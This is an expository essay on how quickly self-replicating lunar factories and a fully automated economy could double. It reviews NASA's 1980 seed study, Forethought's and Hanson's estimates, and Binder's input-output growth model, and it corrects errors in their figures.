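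The best-known closure figure, 90 to 96%, comes from earlier studies of space factories that would make products other than copies of themselves. These factories would probably have imported light items that are hard to make, including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. If imports made up 5 to 10% of its mass, a factory that grew to 100,000 tons would need 5,000 to 10,000 tons of deliveries from Earth.

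### From 100 tons to 100,000

A 100-ton seed that doubles in mass every working year would grow to 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 tons after ten doublings. The team allowed another working year to set up the first seed, so the factory would reach this size 22 calendar years after landing.

In that calculation, each seed-sized unit builds its own copy. Units could instead share the work on each copy, like the group of one-arm machines described earlier. The team called this "fast exponential" growth and gave the time to reach N units as 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N working years, with the first year spent on setup.

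The formula mistakenly allows only half a year for the first copy, which a single unit has to build alone. Allowing a full year moves all the later figures back by one working year.

| Calendar years after landing | Units, each building its own copy | Units working together, as published | Units working together, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 83 | 32 |
| 20 | 512 | 12,367 | 4,551 |
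| 22 | 1,024 | 33,617 | 12,368 |
| 30 | 16,384 | 1.8 million | 680,000 |

The correction reduces the numbers by almost two thirds but hardly affects the long-run growth rate. Units that work together multiply by about 2.7 each working year, so they double in 0.69 working years, or about 17 calendar months. The team's most quotable claim, that yearly output could reach a million tons in ten years, also needs adjusting because it refers to working years and uses the faster formula. With the first copy corrected, output would reach a million tons a little under 22 calendar years after landing.

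The team's second design, from von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* (1980), consists of separate factories, each with a materials plant, a parts plant, a plant for useful goods, and a universal constructor that builds the next factory. It is much larger than Freitas's design. A single factory might use gigawatts of power, and the solar power station in the reference design covers tens of square kilometres.

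Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro didn't want the factories to multiply forever, so each one builds three copies and then switches to making goods. In one plan, a factory builds all three at once, which gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories after three generations. In the other, it builds them one after another, and each copy starts work as soon as it is finished. Each cycle then adds as many new factories as the previous three cycles combined: 1, 2, 4, 7, 13 and so on. After nine cycles the total is 326.

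If building three factories at once takes three times as long as building one, both plans take the same time. Building them in sequence then produces eight times as many factories, because the early copies build factories while the later ones are still under construction. Over many cycles, the sequential plan multiplies the number of factories by about 1.84 per cycle, close to the factor of two for factories that never stop copying.

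Even without a deliberate stop, growth could become slower than exponential because factories take up space. Vidya Taneja and Peter Walsh, who also worked on the summer study, considered identical units packed on a flat surface. Once a square unit has neighbours on all four sides, it has no room for another copy. Only units at the edge can then copy themselves, so the total area increases with the square of the time, as in von Neumann's grid.

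Freitas and Zachary replied that an enclosed unit can still contribute by sending parts to the edge along corridors or by changing its job. This is a fair answer for a small factory, but transport becomes harder as the disc grows. At 1,024 times its original area, the disc needs 1,024 times as much soil each year, but its edge is only 32 times as long, so each metre of edge must carry 32 times as much traffic. The team's other remedy, sending new seeds to distant sites, avoids the problem for much longer. The Moon has room for about three billion seeds, which a single seed would reach after between 31 and 32 doublings.

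### The team's doubts and what followed

The team called its mass and power figures "crude estimates" and described the seed as a proof of principle. The chips require boron, but the team didn't know in what form it occurs on the Moon and so couldn't specify how to extract it. The team included lasers as an illustration and accepted that electron beams or ordinary machine tools might work better.

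The team was more confident about automation. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of machine tool controls, was about to open a plant where robots would build other robots, supervised by 100 people. The team thought the lunar factory's automation could be ready within 10 to 20 years, given enough money. But such a plant still depends on suppliers for much of what it uses, and the team noted that it could copy itself only once it made all its own machines and components.

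In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team judged that lunar materials and known processes were "probably sufficient" for a self-copying factory. It urged NASA to start a laboratory demonstration at once and aim for a working lunar factory early in the twenty-first century. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro had already outlined a 20-year programme, which the team divided into four phases:

- In phase A, a robot arm builds a copy of itself from supplied parts and installs a copy of its own program. The new arm must then build another, which the team called the Fertility Test.
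- In phase B, the arm also builds useful objects from a wider range of supplied parts.
- In phase C, the system receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and has to make its own parts, including those of the machines that make parts.
- In phase D, it starts with soil and ore.

The team expected each of the last two phases to be much harder than the one before. Phase A resembles von Neumann's machine in having a store of parts. The figures for the lunar factory assume that phase D has succeeded.

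NASA didn't fund the programme. Frosch left after the change of administration in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that von Tiesenhausen formally proposed further work but nothing came of it. The roboticist Charles Rosen also failed to interest the National Science Foundation. By 1983 Frosch knew of nobody working seriously on the subject. A later General Dynamics study, summarised in Foresight Institute's *study finds self replicating nanomachines feasible*, found that no large-scale effort had reached even the demonstration stage. So nobody has tested the one-year copying time with real equipment.

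Later designers kept the lunar setting but required less of the first shipment. Philip Metzger and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, calculated that about 12 tons of equipment, landed over roughly 20 years, could be enough. This seed is smaller than NASA's but starts with lower closure, because its first machines can't make all their own parts. People on Earth operate them remotely and send the missing parts, and each generation makes a larger share of the next.

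Alex Ellery of Carleton University revisited the idea of a self-replicating lunar machine in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, which treats the NASA study as a landmark. He has concentrated on the parts that earlier designers expected to import. He proposes to 3D-print electric motors and to replace microchips with vacuum tubes, which a factory could make from lunar materials with much simpler equipment. Vacuum tubes are far bulkier than chips and use more power, so the factory would have much less computing capacity.

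## Estimates from payback times

NASA's team divided the mass of a factory's equipment by its yearly output, but the factory existed only on paper. The same division works for real factories if money replaces mass:

payback time = cost of the equipment / value of what it produces in a year.

A machine that costs $100,000 and adds $50,000 of output a year pays for itself in two years. If its owner could turn that output into more such machines, and didn't need to find workers for them, the payback time would determine how fast the machines multiplied. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought made two estimates of this kind in May 2025, one for all of American manufacturing and one for a single robot. Several steps in their calculations need correcting.

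### American manufacturing and its capital

For its manufacturing estimate, Forethought compares the sector's yearly value added (2.6) with the value of its capital (5.4). Value added is a sector's sales revenue minus what it pays other industries for materials and services. FRED's official statistics page *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) defines it as the sum of employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, and the gross surplus left for owners.

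Forethought prints both figures in billions of dollars, but they must be in trillions. Commerce Department data reproduced by Opportimes (2026) put manufacturing value added at $2,650 billion in 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, puts capital in the construction industry alone at $458 billion in 2022, so capital in all of manufacturing can't have been only $5.4 billion. The error doesn't change the result, because the units cancel.

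Dividing capital (5.4) by annual output (2.6) gives a payback time of about 2.1 years. Forethought's summary table inverts its ratios. Dividing output by capital gives 0.48 per year, which is a growth rate, not a payback time.

The payback time isn't the doubling time either. The two would be equal if the sector stored its output for 2.1 years and then switched on a complete second set of factories. If each new machine instead starts work as soon as it is finished, capital grows continuously at 0.48 per year, and

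doubling time = ln 2 × payback time ≈ 0.69 × 2.1 ≈ 1.4 years.

If the sector reinvested only once a year, the answer would be about 1.8 years.

Actual manufacturing grows far more slowly. Real value added in US manufacturing rose from $2,281 billion in 2022 to $2,397 billion in 2025 (FRED), a pace at which it would double in 42 years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains the difference. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Many more factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them. The 1.4-year figure therefore applies to an economy in which machines have removed the shortage of workers and owners reinvest everything.

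It also leaves out the suppliers. According to NIST, the US standards agency, manufacturing accounted for 11.4% of American output in 2022, but about 24% once the value added by its suppliers is included. More than half of the value in manufactured goods comes from mines, power companies, hauliers and other businesses whose capital isn't part of the 5.4 trillion. These businesses would have to grow as fast as the manufacturers. If their capital took four years to pay for itself, the payback time for the whole chain would be 3.1 years and the doubling time 2.1 years.

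### A robot that pays for itself in five months

Forethought estimates much faster growth for robots. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. If robots could turn their earnings directly into more robots, their number would double in three and a half months.

The $240,000 is already based on almost continuous work. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it comes to about $27 an hour, just above the $13 to $26 that Forethought quotes for American labourers. Over an ordinary working year of 2,000 hours, it would be $120 an hour. Shortening the payback time again because robots can work at night would therefore count the same hours twice. At $13 an hour, a robot working non-stop would earn back its price in ten and a half months.

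In a newer and even shorter estimate, Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. He argues that mass production should bring the price of a humanoid down to tens of thousands of dollars, because it uses much the same parts as a car. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500. Yet Binder concludes, from data on the whole economy, that full automation would allow output to double only about once a year.

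These two results are compatible because a wage measures what an hour of labour is worth in today's economy, where machines are plentiful and workers are scarce. A robot in a car plant can earn $30 an hour because the plant already has the building, press, steel and electricity it needs. If there were ten times as many robots but no more presses, an additional robot would earn far less, so its payback time would be far longer even at the same price.

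American manufacturing gives a rough idea of how much other equipment each robot would need. NIST counts 15.2 million employees in 2022, which works out to about $355,000 of capital and $171,000 of annual value added per employee. A $100,000 robot that takes over one worker's job, on the same schedule, and the capital it needs would therefore cost $455,000 together and pay for themselves in 2.7 years. Most of the gap between Forethought's two estimates arises because the robot estimate leaves out the factory.

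### Wear and the cost of replacing workers

Both estimates also leave out wear, which slows the growth of capital just as retirements slow the growth of the robot stock. If 10% of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate in the manufacturing estimate falls from 0.48 to 0.38 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.4 years to 1.8. The robot estimate hardly changes, because 0.1 is a small reduction in a growth rate of 2.4 a year.

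Value added also includes employees' pay, so treating all of it as available for new factories means assuming that whatever replaces the employees costs nothing. A $100,000 robot for each of the 15.2 million workers would cost $1.5 trillion, raising the capital from $5.4 trillion to $6.9 trillion and reducing the growth rate to 0.38 before allowing for wear. With $30,000 robots the rate would be 0.44.

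Fewer robots would be enough if each worked more than one shift. One robot can replace a day worker and a night worker but not two people who work side by side, so a robot's ability to work longer hours reduces the number needed only if the factory runs longer hours too.

The robots also need computers to control them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes both in a more technical calculation, with robots at $30,000, and finds that they reduce the economy's maximum growth rate by less than a tenth. But the amount of computing a robot worker would need is very uncertain.

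### Hours, management, buildings and haste

Forethought considers four further adjustments. Round-the-clock work and AI direction would speed up growth, while the need for new factories and the cost of rushing would slow it down.

A factory that runs one 40-hour shift a week could in principle produce 4.2 times as much by running all 168 hours. The average gain would be much smaller, because refineries, steelworks and chip plants already run day and night, and every machine has to stop for maintenance. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that staffing all American plants around the clock, with realistic stoppages, would increase growth by about 40%. That alone would cut the manufacturing estimate from 1.4 years to about one.

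To estimate how much AI direction could raise productivity, Forethought uses productivity differences between workers and between firms. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply it by 1.7 to 3.7. Forethought uses two standard deviations for firms instead of three because better management can't quickly improve poor equipment.

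Only part of these gains would shorten a payback time. Somebody who packs boxes twice as fast may need no new equipment, but a furnace worker can't make steel melt faster by moving more quickly. And the gain from instructing human workers disappears once robots have replaced them. The doubling time depends on how much more an AI manager could get out of the same machines, through fewer breakdowns, less waste and better scheduling. The studies of workers and firms don't measure that directly.

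New factories take time to build. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that construction takes six to nine months at best in China, more often 10 to 12, and two years or more in most Western countries. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average dollar waits for roughly half the construction time. With an average wait of L years, today's output comes from capital that the economy paid for L years ago, when it was smaller. The growth rate g then satisfies

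g = (yearly output / capital) × e^(−gL).

In the manufacturing estimate, a six-month wait raises the doubling time from 1.4 years to 1.8, and a one-year wait raises it to 2.0.

Builders can shorten the wait by paying for night crews, air freight and spare machines. Cutting the average wait from a year to six months speeds up growth if it adds less than about 19% to the cost of capital. For an economy that already doubled every year, the threshold would be about 40%. Builders therefore have some choice over how much to spend on speed, and those in a fast-growing economy would choose to hurry more often than firms do today.

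The table applies the corrections cumulatively to the manufacturing estimate. The rate of wear, the six-month wait and the gain from management are round numbers chosen for illustration. The table leaves out the suppliers' capital and any extra cost of rushing.

| Assumption added | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All value added reinvested without delay | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
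| A $100,000 robot for every worker | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| 10% of capital wears out each year | 0.28 | 2.5 years |
| New capital waits six months on average | 0.23 | 3.0 years |
| Longer hours raise output by 40% | 0.34 | 2.0 years |
| AI management doubles output from the same equipment | 0.66 | 1.1 years |

A doubling time of about a year is possible on these figures, but it depends on the gain from management, which is the least certain assumption in the table. Without that gain, the doubling time is two years.

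### One year or a few years

Forethought gives two different estimates of the first doubling time. Its main text puts it "on the order of a year", and the summary in the Forethought forum post also says the machinery would copy itself about once a year. But the appendix that should support this figure estimates "a few years, rather than months or decades". A later calculation of how fast robots might eventually double again starts from one year.

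The appendix supports its longer figure with historical cases. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in number about every two years while demand was high. These cases show that industry can expand this quickly, but they don't measure how fast a complete set of factories could copy itself. Like the growth of the robot stock, they reflect customers' demand and help from a much larger economy.

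Forethought also expects the real doubling time to be shorter than in its hypothetical case, because people would help to build robots and existing factories could switch to making them. Both would speed up growth in the early years but wouldn't change the steady rate. The corrected figures fit a doubling time of one to three years, and the slower half of that range doesn't require better management.

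### Factories that produce their own weight

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects much faster growth. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he states that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. Human workers multiply far more slowly, and capital is of little use without them. He argues that the economy could double every month or so if machines could replace almost all workers.

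Hanson supports this with an AK model, in which yearly output equals capital, K, multiplied by a constant, A. If the economy reinvests everything and nothing wears out, it grows at the rate A. Forethought's manufacturing estimate is this kind of calculation, with A equal to 0.48. Doubling every month requires A to be 8.3, which means that $100 of capital produces $830 of output a year and pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder's $30,000 robot meets that standard if the robot is the only capital counted. American manufacturing falls short by a factor of 17. Monthly doubling is possible in the model, but the model gives no reason to expect A to be that high.

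Hanson's post gives no derivation for "a few weeks to a few months", but comparisons of mass often produce numbers of that size. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces its own weight in cars about every five months. Such a comparison can give a short time for almost any factory, even one whose products can't be used to build another factory. For example, a 500-ton bakery that bakes five tons of bread a day produces its own weight in 100 days.

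Cars are more like factory equipment than bread is, since cars and factory equipment both contain steel, motors and wiring. But a car plant makes none of the presses, paint shops, robot arms or buildings it needs. It could buy them with the money from selling cars, but then the speed of growth would depend on how quickly the makers of presses could expand. If the plant made presses instead of cars, it would need different tools and would produce fewer tons a year.

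A chain of plants can take much longer to copy itself than each plant takes to handle its own weight. Suppose a mine, a steelworks, a parts plant and an assembly plant each weigh 100,000 tons and each handle 240,000 tons a year. Each plant handles its own weight in five months. But a copy of the whole chain weighs 400,000 tons, and if nothing goes to waste, all of that has to pass through all four plants, which takes 20 months.

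Machinery also takes more work per ton than cars do. Suppose that a tenth of the copy consists of gears, bearings and other precise parts, which the parts plant makes at a tenth of its normal speed. That tenth takes the plant 20 months, and the rest takes another 18. The copy therefore takes more than three years, although each plant still handles its own weight in ordinary goods every five months. A larger parts plant would shorten the time, but the chain would then have to copy a larger plant.

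Price is a better measure than mass of how much work a part takes to make. A ton of bearings costs more than a ton of car doors largely because it takes more labour and machine time to make. This is a good reason to prefer Forethought's comparison of values, despite its errors, to a comparison of weights.

### Extrapolating from farming and industry

Hanson's other argument, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, doesn't involve factories. He divides human history into periods of steady growth separated by sudden accelerations.

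| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

Hanson writes that if another acceleration multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But his own figures imply slower growth. Dividing his starting doubling time of 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Doubling in a week would require growth nearly 800 times faster. Today's doubling time of about 23 years would give a range of roughly one to five months.

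The evidence for the pattern is thin. The figure for hunter-gatherers measures population, not output, and comes from two points, about 10,000 early humans and about 4 million people some 2 million years later. Hanson suggests that the growth of animal brains, and perhaps of the universe before them, might supply earlier examples, but calls these very speculative. That leaves two speed-ups, too few to establish how large the next would be. The second was about a quarter as large as the first, and if the next shrank by the same factor, growth would accelerate about 14 times and the economy would double in about a year.

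Hanson does offer a reason to expect an acceleration. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so replacing human labour would affect the whole economy in a way that improving one industry could not. But he estimates that the ability to make workers as quickly as needed "could easily double or quadruple growth rates", which would reduce a 15-year doubling time only to between four and eight years. In his forecast, the rest of the acceleration comes from cheaper computing and faster innovation. His monthly doubling therefore depends on improving technology, whereas Forethought's initial estimates hold the design of machines fixed. Hanson's earlier growth model, from 2001, gave a much slower rate, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists it among the estimates that agree with doubling in about a year.

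The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), predicts that the world economy will never double in a year, "much less monthly", because it faces too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He may be right about a single year, since modest delays and costs are enough to raise the doubling time in the manufacturing estimate to two or three years. If every new machine had to wait three years before starting work, the original doubling time of 1.4 years would rise to 2.9, but the wait would have to exceed 90 years to bring growth down to 3% a year. A bottleneck that kept growth near its present rate would therefore have to do more than delay machines. It could, for example, leave essential jobs that only people could do, or stop owners from reinvesting most of what the machines produced.

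## Growth rates computed from input-output tables

Dividing a sector's capital by its output gives a payback time for that sector alone, so the capital its suppliers need has to be guessed. Von Neumann showed in the 1930s how to calculate the growth rate of a whole economy whose industries supply one another. In the same decade, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which contain the figures needed for the calculation. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, combined von Neumann's method with these tables in 2026. He found that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double in about a year, although some of his figures for energy and saving point to two years or more.

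### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann presented his model at a Princeton seminar in the winter of 1932 and published it in German a few years later. The English translation is *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). Its economy consists of processes that each turn fixed quantities of some goods into fixed quantities of others in one unit of time. Doubling a process's inputs doubles its outputs. A process that uses a machine takes it as an input and returns it as an output, slightly more worn, and von Neumann treated the worn machine as a different good from a new one.

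The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. For any mix of processes, each good has a ratio of the amount produced to the amount used up, and the economy can't keep expanding by a factor greater than the lowest of these ratios. A better mix raises the lowest ratio, but only up to a maximum, which is the expansion factor corresponding to the von Neumann growth rate. Von Neumann proved that this maximum exists and depends only on the available processes. He also proved that it equals the interest factor in a competitive market, where no process earns a profit beyond interest.

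Von Neumann assumed that labour can expand without limit and that workers consume only necessities, so that everything else goes back into production. Neither assumption fits an economy of people. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* quotes the economist Richard Goodwin, who reviewed the paper for a colleague in 1938 or 1939 and "rashly judged it to be totally unrealistic", but later called it one of the great works of the century. Both assumptions suit a robot economy much better, because factories can make robots just as they make other goods, and a robot's necessities are electricity and spare parts.

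### The equation

Leontief's input-output tables list what every industry buys from every other industry to make its product. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

To turn such a table into a growth rate, *The AI Industrial Explosion* accounts for where each industry's output goes. Let x be a list of yearly outputs in dollars, with one entry per industry. If nobody consumes anything and the economy doesn't trade, output has three uses:

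- Ax is the output that industries use up in making other goods. One entry of A gives the dollars of steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
- Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment and buildings.
- B · dx/dt is the output that becomes new capital. One entry of B gives the dollars of machine tools that a carmaker must own for each dollar of cars it makes in a year. If yearly output rises, capital has to rise in proportion.

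Adding the three uses gives

x = Ax + Dx + B · dx/dt.

If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, and the equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each good after current inputs and replacements. The right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires.

With only one industry, the letters stand for ordinary numbers. Suppose that a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs, requires a dollar of capital and wears out 10 cents of that capital a year. Then 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = g × 1, so g is 0.4 per year and the economy doubles in 1.7 years. Dividing sales by capital would give a rate of 1, because it ignores the inputs used up and the capital worn out.

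With many industries, the equation can take the form

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x.

The inverse matrix adds up requirements along the whole supply chain, including the steel in a lathe, the ore and electricity used to make the steel, and the turbines that generate the electricity. In effect, 1/g is the payback time of the entire chain, which is 2.5 years in the one-industry case.

### Why the fastest growth needs one particular mix

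A two-industry example shows why the mix matters. A ton of machines contains half a ton of steel, the ore is free, and nothing wears out. The machine works needs one ton of machines to make one ton of machines a year, and the steelworks needs two tons of machines to make one ton of steel a year.

The economy grows fastest at only one ratio of steel capacity to machine-making capacity. If it can make just the half ton of steel that each ton of machines requires, it holds 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 tons of machinery for each ton it makes in a year. It then grows at 0.5 per year and doubles in 1.4 years. With twice as much steel capacity, it holds 3 tons of machinery for the same output and grows at only 0.33 per year, because half the steel it can make has no use. With half as much steel capacity, it also grows at 0.33 per year, because the machine works stands idle half the time.

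The same holds for hundreds of industries. Under fairly mild conditions, the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra, guarantees that exactly one mix can sustain the highest rate. Industries that contribute little to producing capital shrink to a small share of this mix. Today's American economy has a very different mix, and a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how long the shift to the fastest-growing one would take.

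### Four hundred industries and what they own

Binder uses the American input-output tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, and keeps the 398 goods and services that match an industry in the tables. For each industry he adds data on its equipment and buildings, covering about 60 types of asset, and on how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and structures 2 to 4%.

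Private industry also depends on capital it doesn't own, so Binder adds $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public electric utilities. This raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

The capital figures are coarser than the rest. Official statistics divide capital among only about 70 industries, so Binder gives every detailed industry the capital-to-output ratio of its broader group. This method assigns a maker of simple pumps and a maker of precision machine tools the same amount of capital per dollar of output.

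He calculates every result for four ways of running the same equipment. "Current" means present hours and idle time. "Full production" means no idle machines during existing shifts. "Emergency" means that every plant runs day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stops for maintenance and tool changes. "Continuous" means running all 168 hours of the week without stopping.

| Assumption added | Current | Full production | Emergency | Continuous |
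|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The figures are annual growth rates, and each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it. With lags but no consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in about nine months if it runs continuously. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between those two columns, since robots could change tools and do repairs faster than human crews. The continuous column allows no time for repairs, so its figures are upper limits.

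Running hours affect the growth rate more than most of the costs in the table do. With free labour, moving from current hours to continuous running more than doubles the rate. This assumes that machines wear out with age rather than use. If they wore out in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would fall modestly, by 2.5 percentage points at emergency utilisation and about 9 points with continuous running.

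At current hours and with free labour, Binder's rate of 0.61 is higher than the 0.48 that Forethought's figures give for American manufacturing, even though Binder also counts suppliers, wear and public roads. The mix of industries is probably part of the reason. Today's manufacturing includes many refineries and chemical plants, which need a lot of capital, while the fastest-growing economy spends heavily on construction, an industry that owns relatively little equipment.

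### Robots and computing power

Binder accounts for the cost of replacing workers by adding two industries to the table, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. He assumes that a $30,000 body working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees who each cost $70,000 a year, so replacing physical work takes roughly 10 cents of robot capital for each dollar of yearly pay. A $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers of any kind, which adds another 5 cents.

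Both numbers are uncertain. Binder puts the current price of a full humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and thinks mass production could plausibly bring the cost below $100,000. The server figure is based on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would plausibly match a human brain, with a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000.

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. Binder writes in his August article that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, but his results contradict this. At the central estimate, robots and computing account for about 0.09 years of a payback time of 1.27 years. A tenfold increase raises their contribution to about 0.9 years, nearly half of the new total.

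The assumption that one robot replaces four workers holds only in factories that run day and night. At current hours, many day workers would each take one robot to replace, so the true rate in the "current" column would lie between 0.56 and the 0.33 that Binder finds with tenfold costs.

### An economy of construction, machinery and metals

The mix that grows fastest looks very different from the present American economy.

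| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 times |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 times |
| Robot bodies | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

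Construction, machinery and the two metal industries together grow from about 7% of output to half of it. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because prices would change as the mix of industries changed. Even so, an economy with this mix needs hardly any restaurants, law firms or hospitals. Contrary to a common objection, machines could therefore support rapid physical growth even if they couldn't replace lawyers or babysitters.

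Robots are a small share of what a robot economy has to copy. Most of it is buildings, machine tools and metal, which confirms that the five-month payback of a single robot is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy grows.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Growth uses up the best deposits first. For metals, Binder assumes that the capital needed for mining rises in inverse proportion to the ore's grade, since miners must dig and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal from ore of half the grade. Copper is the most important case. Its ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would take about as much copper as people have mined so far.

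He estimates that the grade of copper ore would fall to 0.37% for an economy twice as large as today's, 0.25% for one five times as large and 0.15% for one ten times as large. The capital needed per ton would be 1.4, 2 and 3.3 times today's level, respectively. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium, which makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, could replace copper in cables. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Iron, the main metal in machinery and buildings, would need only 1.4 times as much capital per ton in an economy ten times as large.

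These costs barely affect growth because mining is a small part of the chain. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much capital, the growth rate at emergency utilisation would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

Oil and gas matter more, since a tenfold rise in their capital needs would reduce the rate to 0.41. People have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, roughly half of all that is recoverable, and about 1,500 billion remain. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the recoverable oil that remains. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

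The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Binder's figures support this for oil, which would become a limit well before GDP grew 30-fold. His answer is to change the energy source. The next table gives his growth rates at emergency utilisation, before accounting for any lags, with projected costs for 2030.

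| Energy supply | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar panels without storage can't run a factory at night, and four hours of batteries wouldn't last until morning. That leaves nuclear power, a mixture of sources, or more batteries than the table includes.

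Binder doesn't use these figures in his main results. He assumes only that mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital, which gives 0.70, and he says this covers the switch to a renewable grid. His own calculations for a fully electric economy with reliable power give 0.45 to 0.50. Using 2030 costs also departs slightly from his rule of holding technology fixed. With 2023 costs, solar power and batteries give only 0.37.

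Depletion also means none of these rates could hold for long. The estimates for metals stop at an economy ten times today's size. A robot economy that started at the present scale of industry and doubled every 1.2 years would reach that size in four years.

### Waiting for factories

New capital produces nothing until it is finished. At a growth rate of 0.8, money tied up in construction for two years could otherwise have more than doubled.

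The correction for an average wait of L years is the same as in the manufacturing estimate. In the one-industry example, the equation changes from g = 0.4 to

g × e^(gL) = 0.4.

A wait of half a year gives g ≈ 0.34, and the doubling time rises from 1.7 years to two.

Binder applies the same correction to the full table. His main results use an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The six-month wait corresponds to about a year of construction, which is longer than the 168 days Tesla's Shanghai plant took but much shorter than most Western projects take.

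Even with longer waits, growth stays far above its present rate. At emergency utilisation, before the allowance for costlier mining, a two-year wait for structures and a six-month wait for equipment reduce the rate from 0.79 to 0.46. An average wait of two years means four years of construction, longer than most factories take. Structures and equipment have roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing economy, so an extra month's wait for machines slows growth about as much as an extra month's wait for buildings.

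Binder's standard waits give the electric economy a slower growth rate than his headline figure. If structures and equipment count equally, the average wait is three and a half months. At 2030 costs, an economy using either of the two reliable electric options then grows at 0.40 to 0.44 per year and doubles in 1.6 to 1.7 years. With solar power and batteries at 2023 costs, the doubling time is about two years. Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy "closer to two years than one".

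### How much of the output goes back into growth

All the rates so far assume that nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. To allow for consumption, Binder imagines a single planner who weighs goods today against more goods later. In the standard version of this model, which the economist Frank Ramsey introduced, the best growth rate is

g = (gᵥ − ρ) / η,

where gᵥ is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the planner's impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results match an impatience of 0.1 per year and an η of 1.5. At emergency utilisation, (0.59 − 0.1) / 1.5 is about 0.32, which means a doubling time of 2.2 years. With continuous running the rate is 0.57 and the doubling time 1.2 years.

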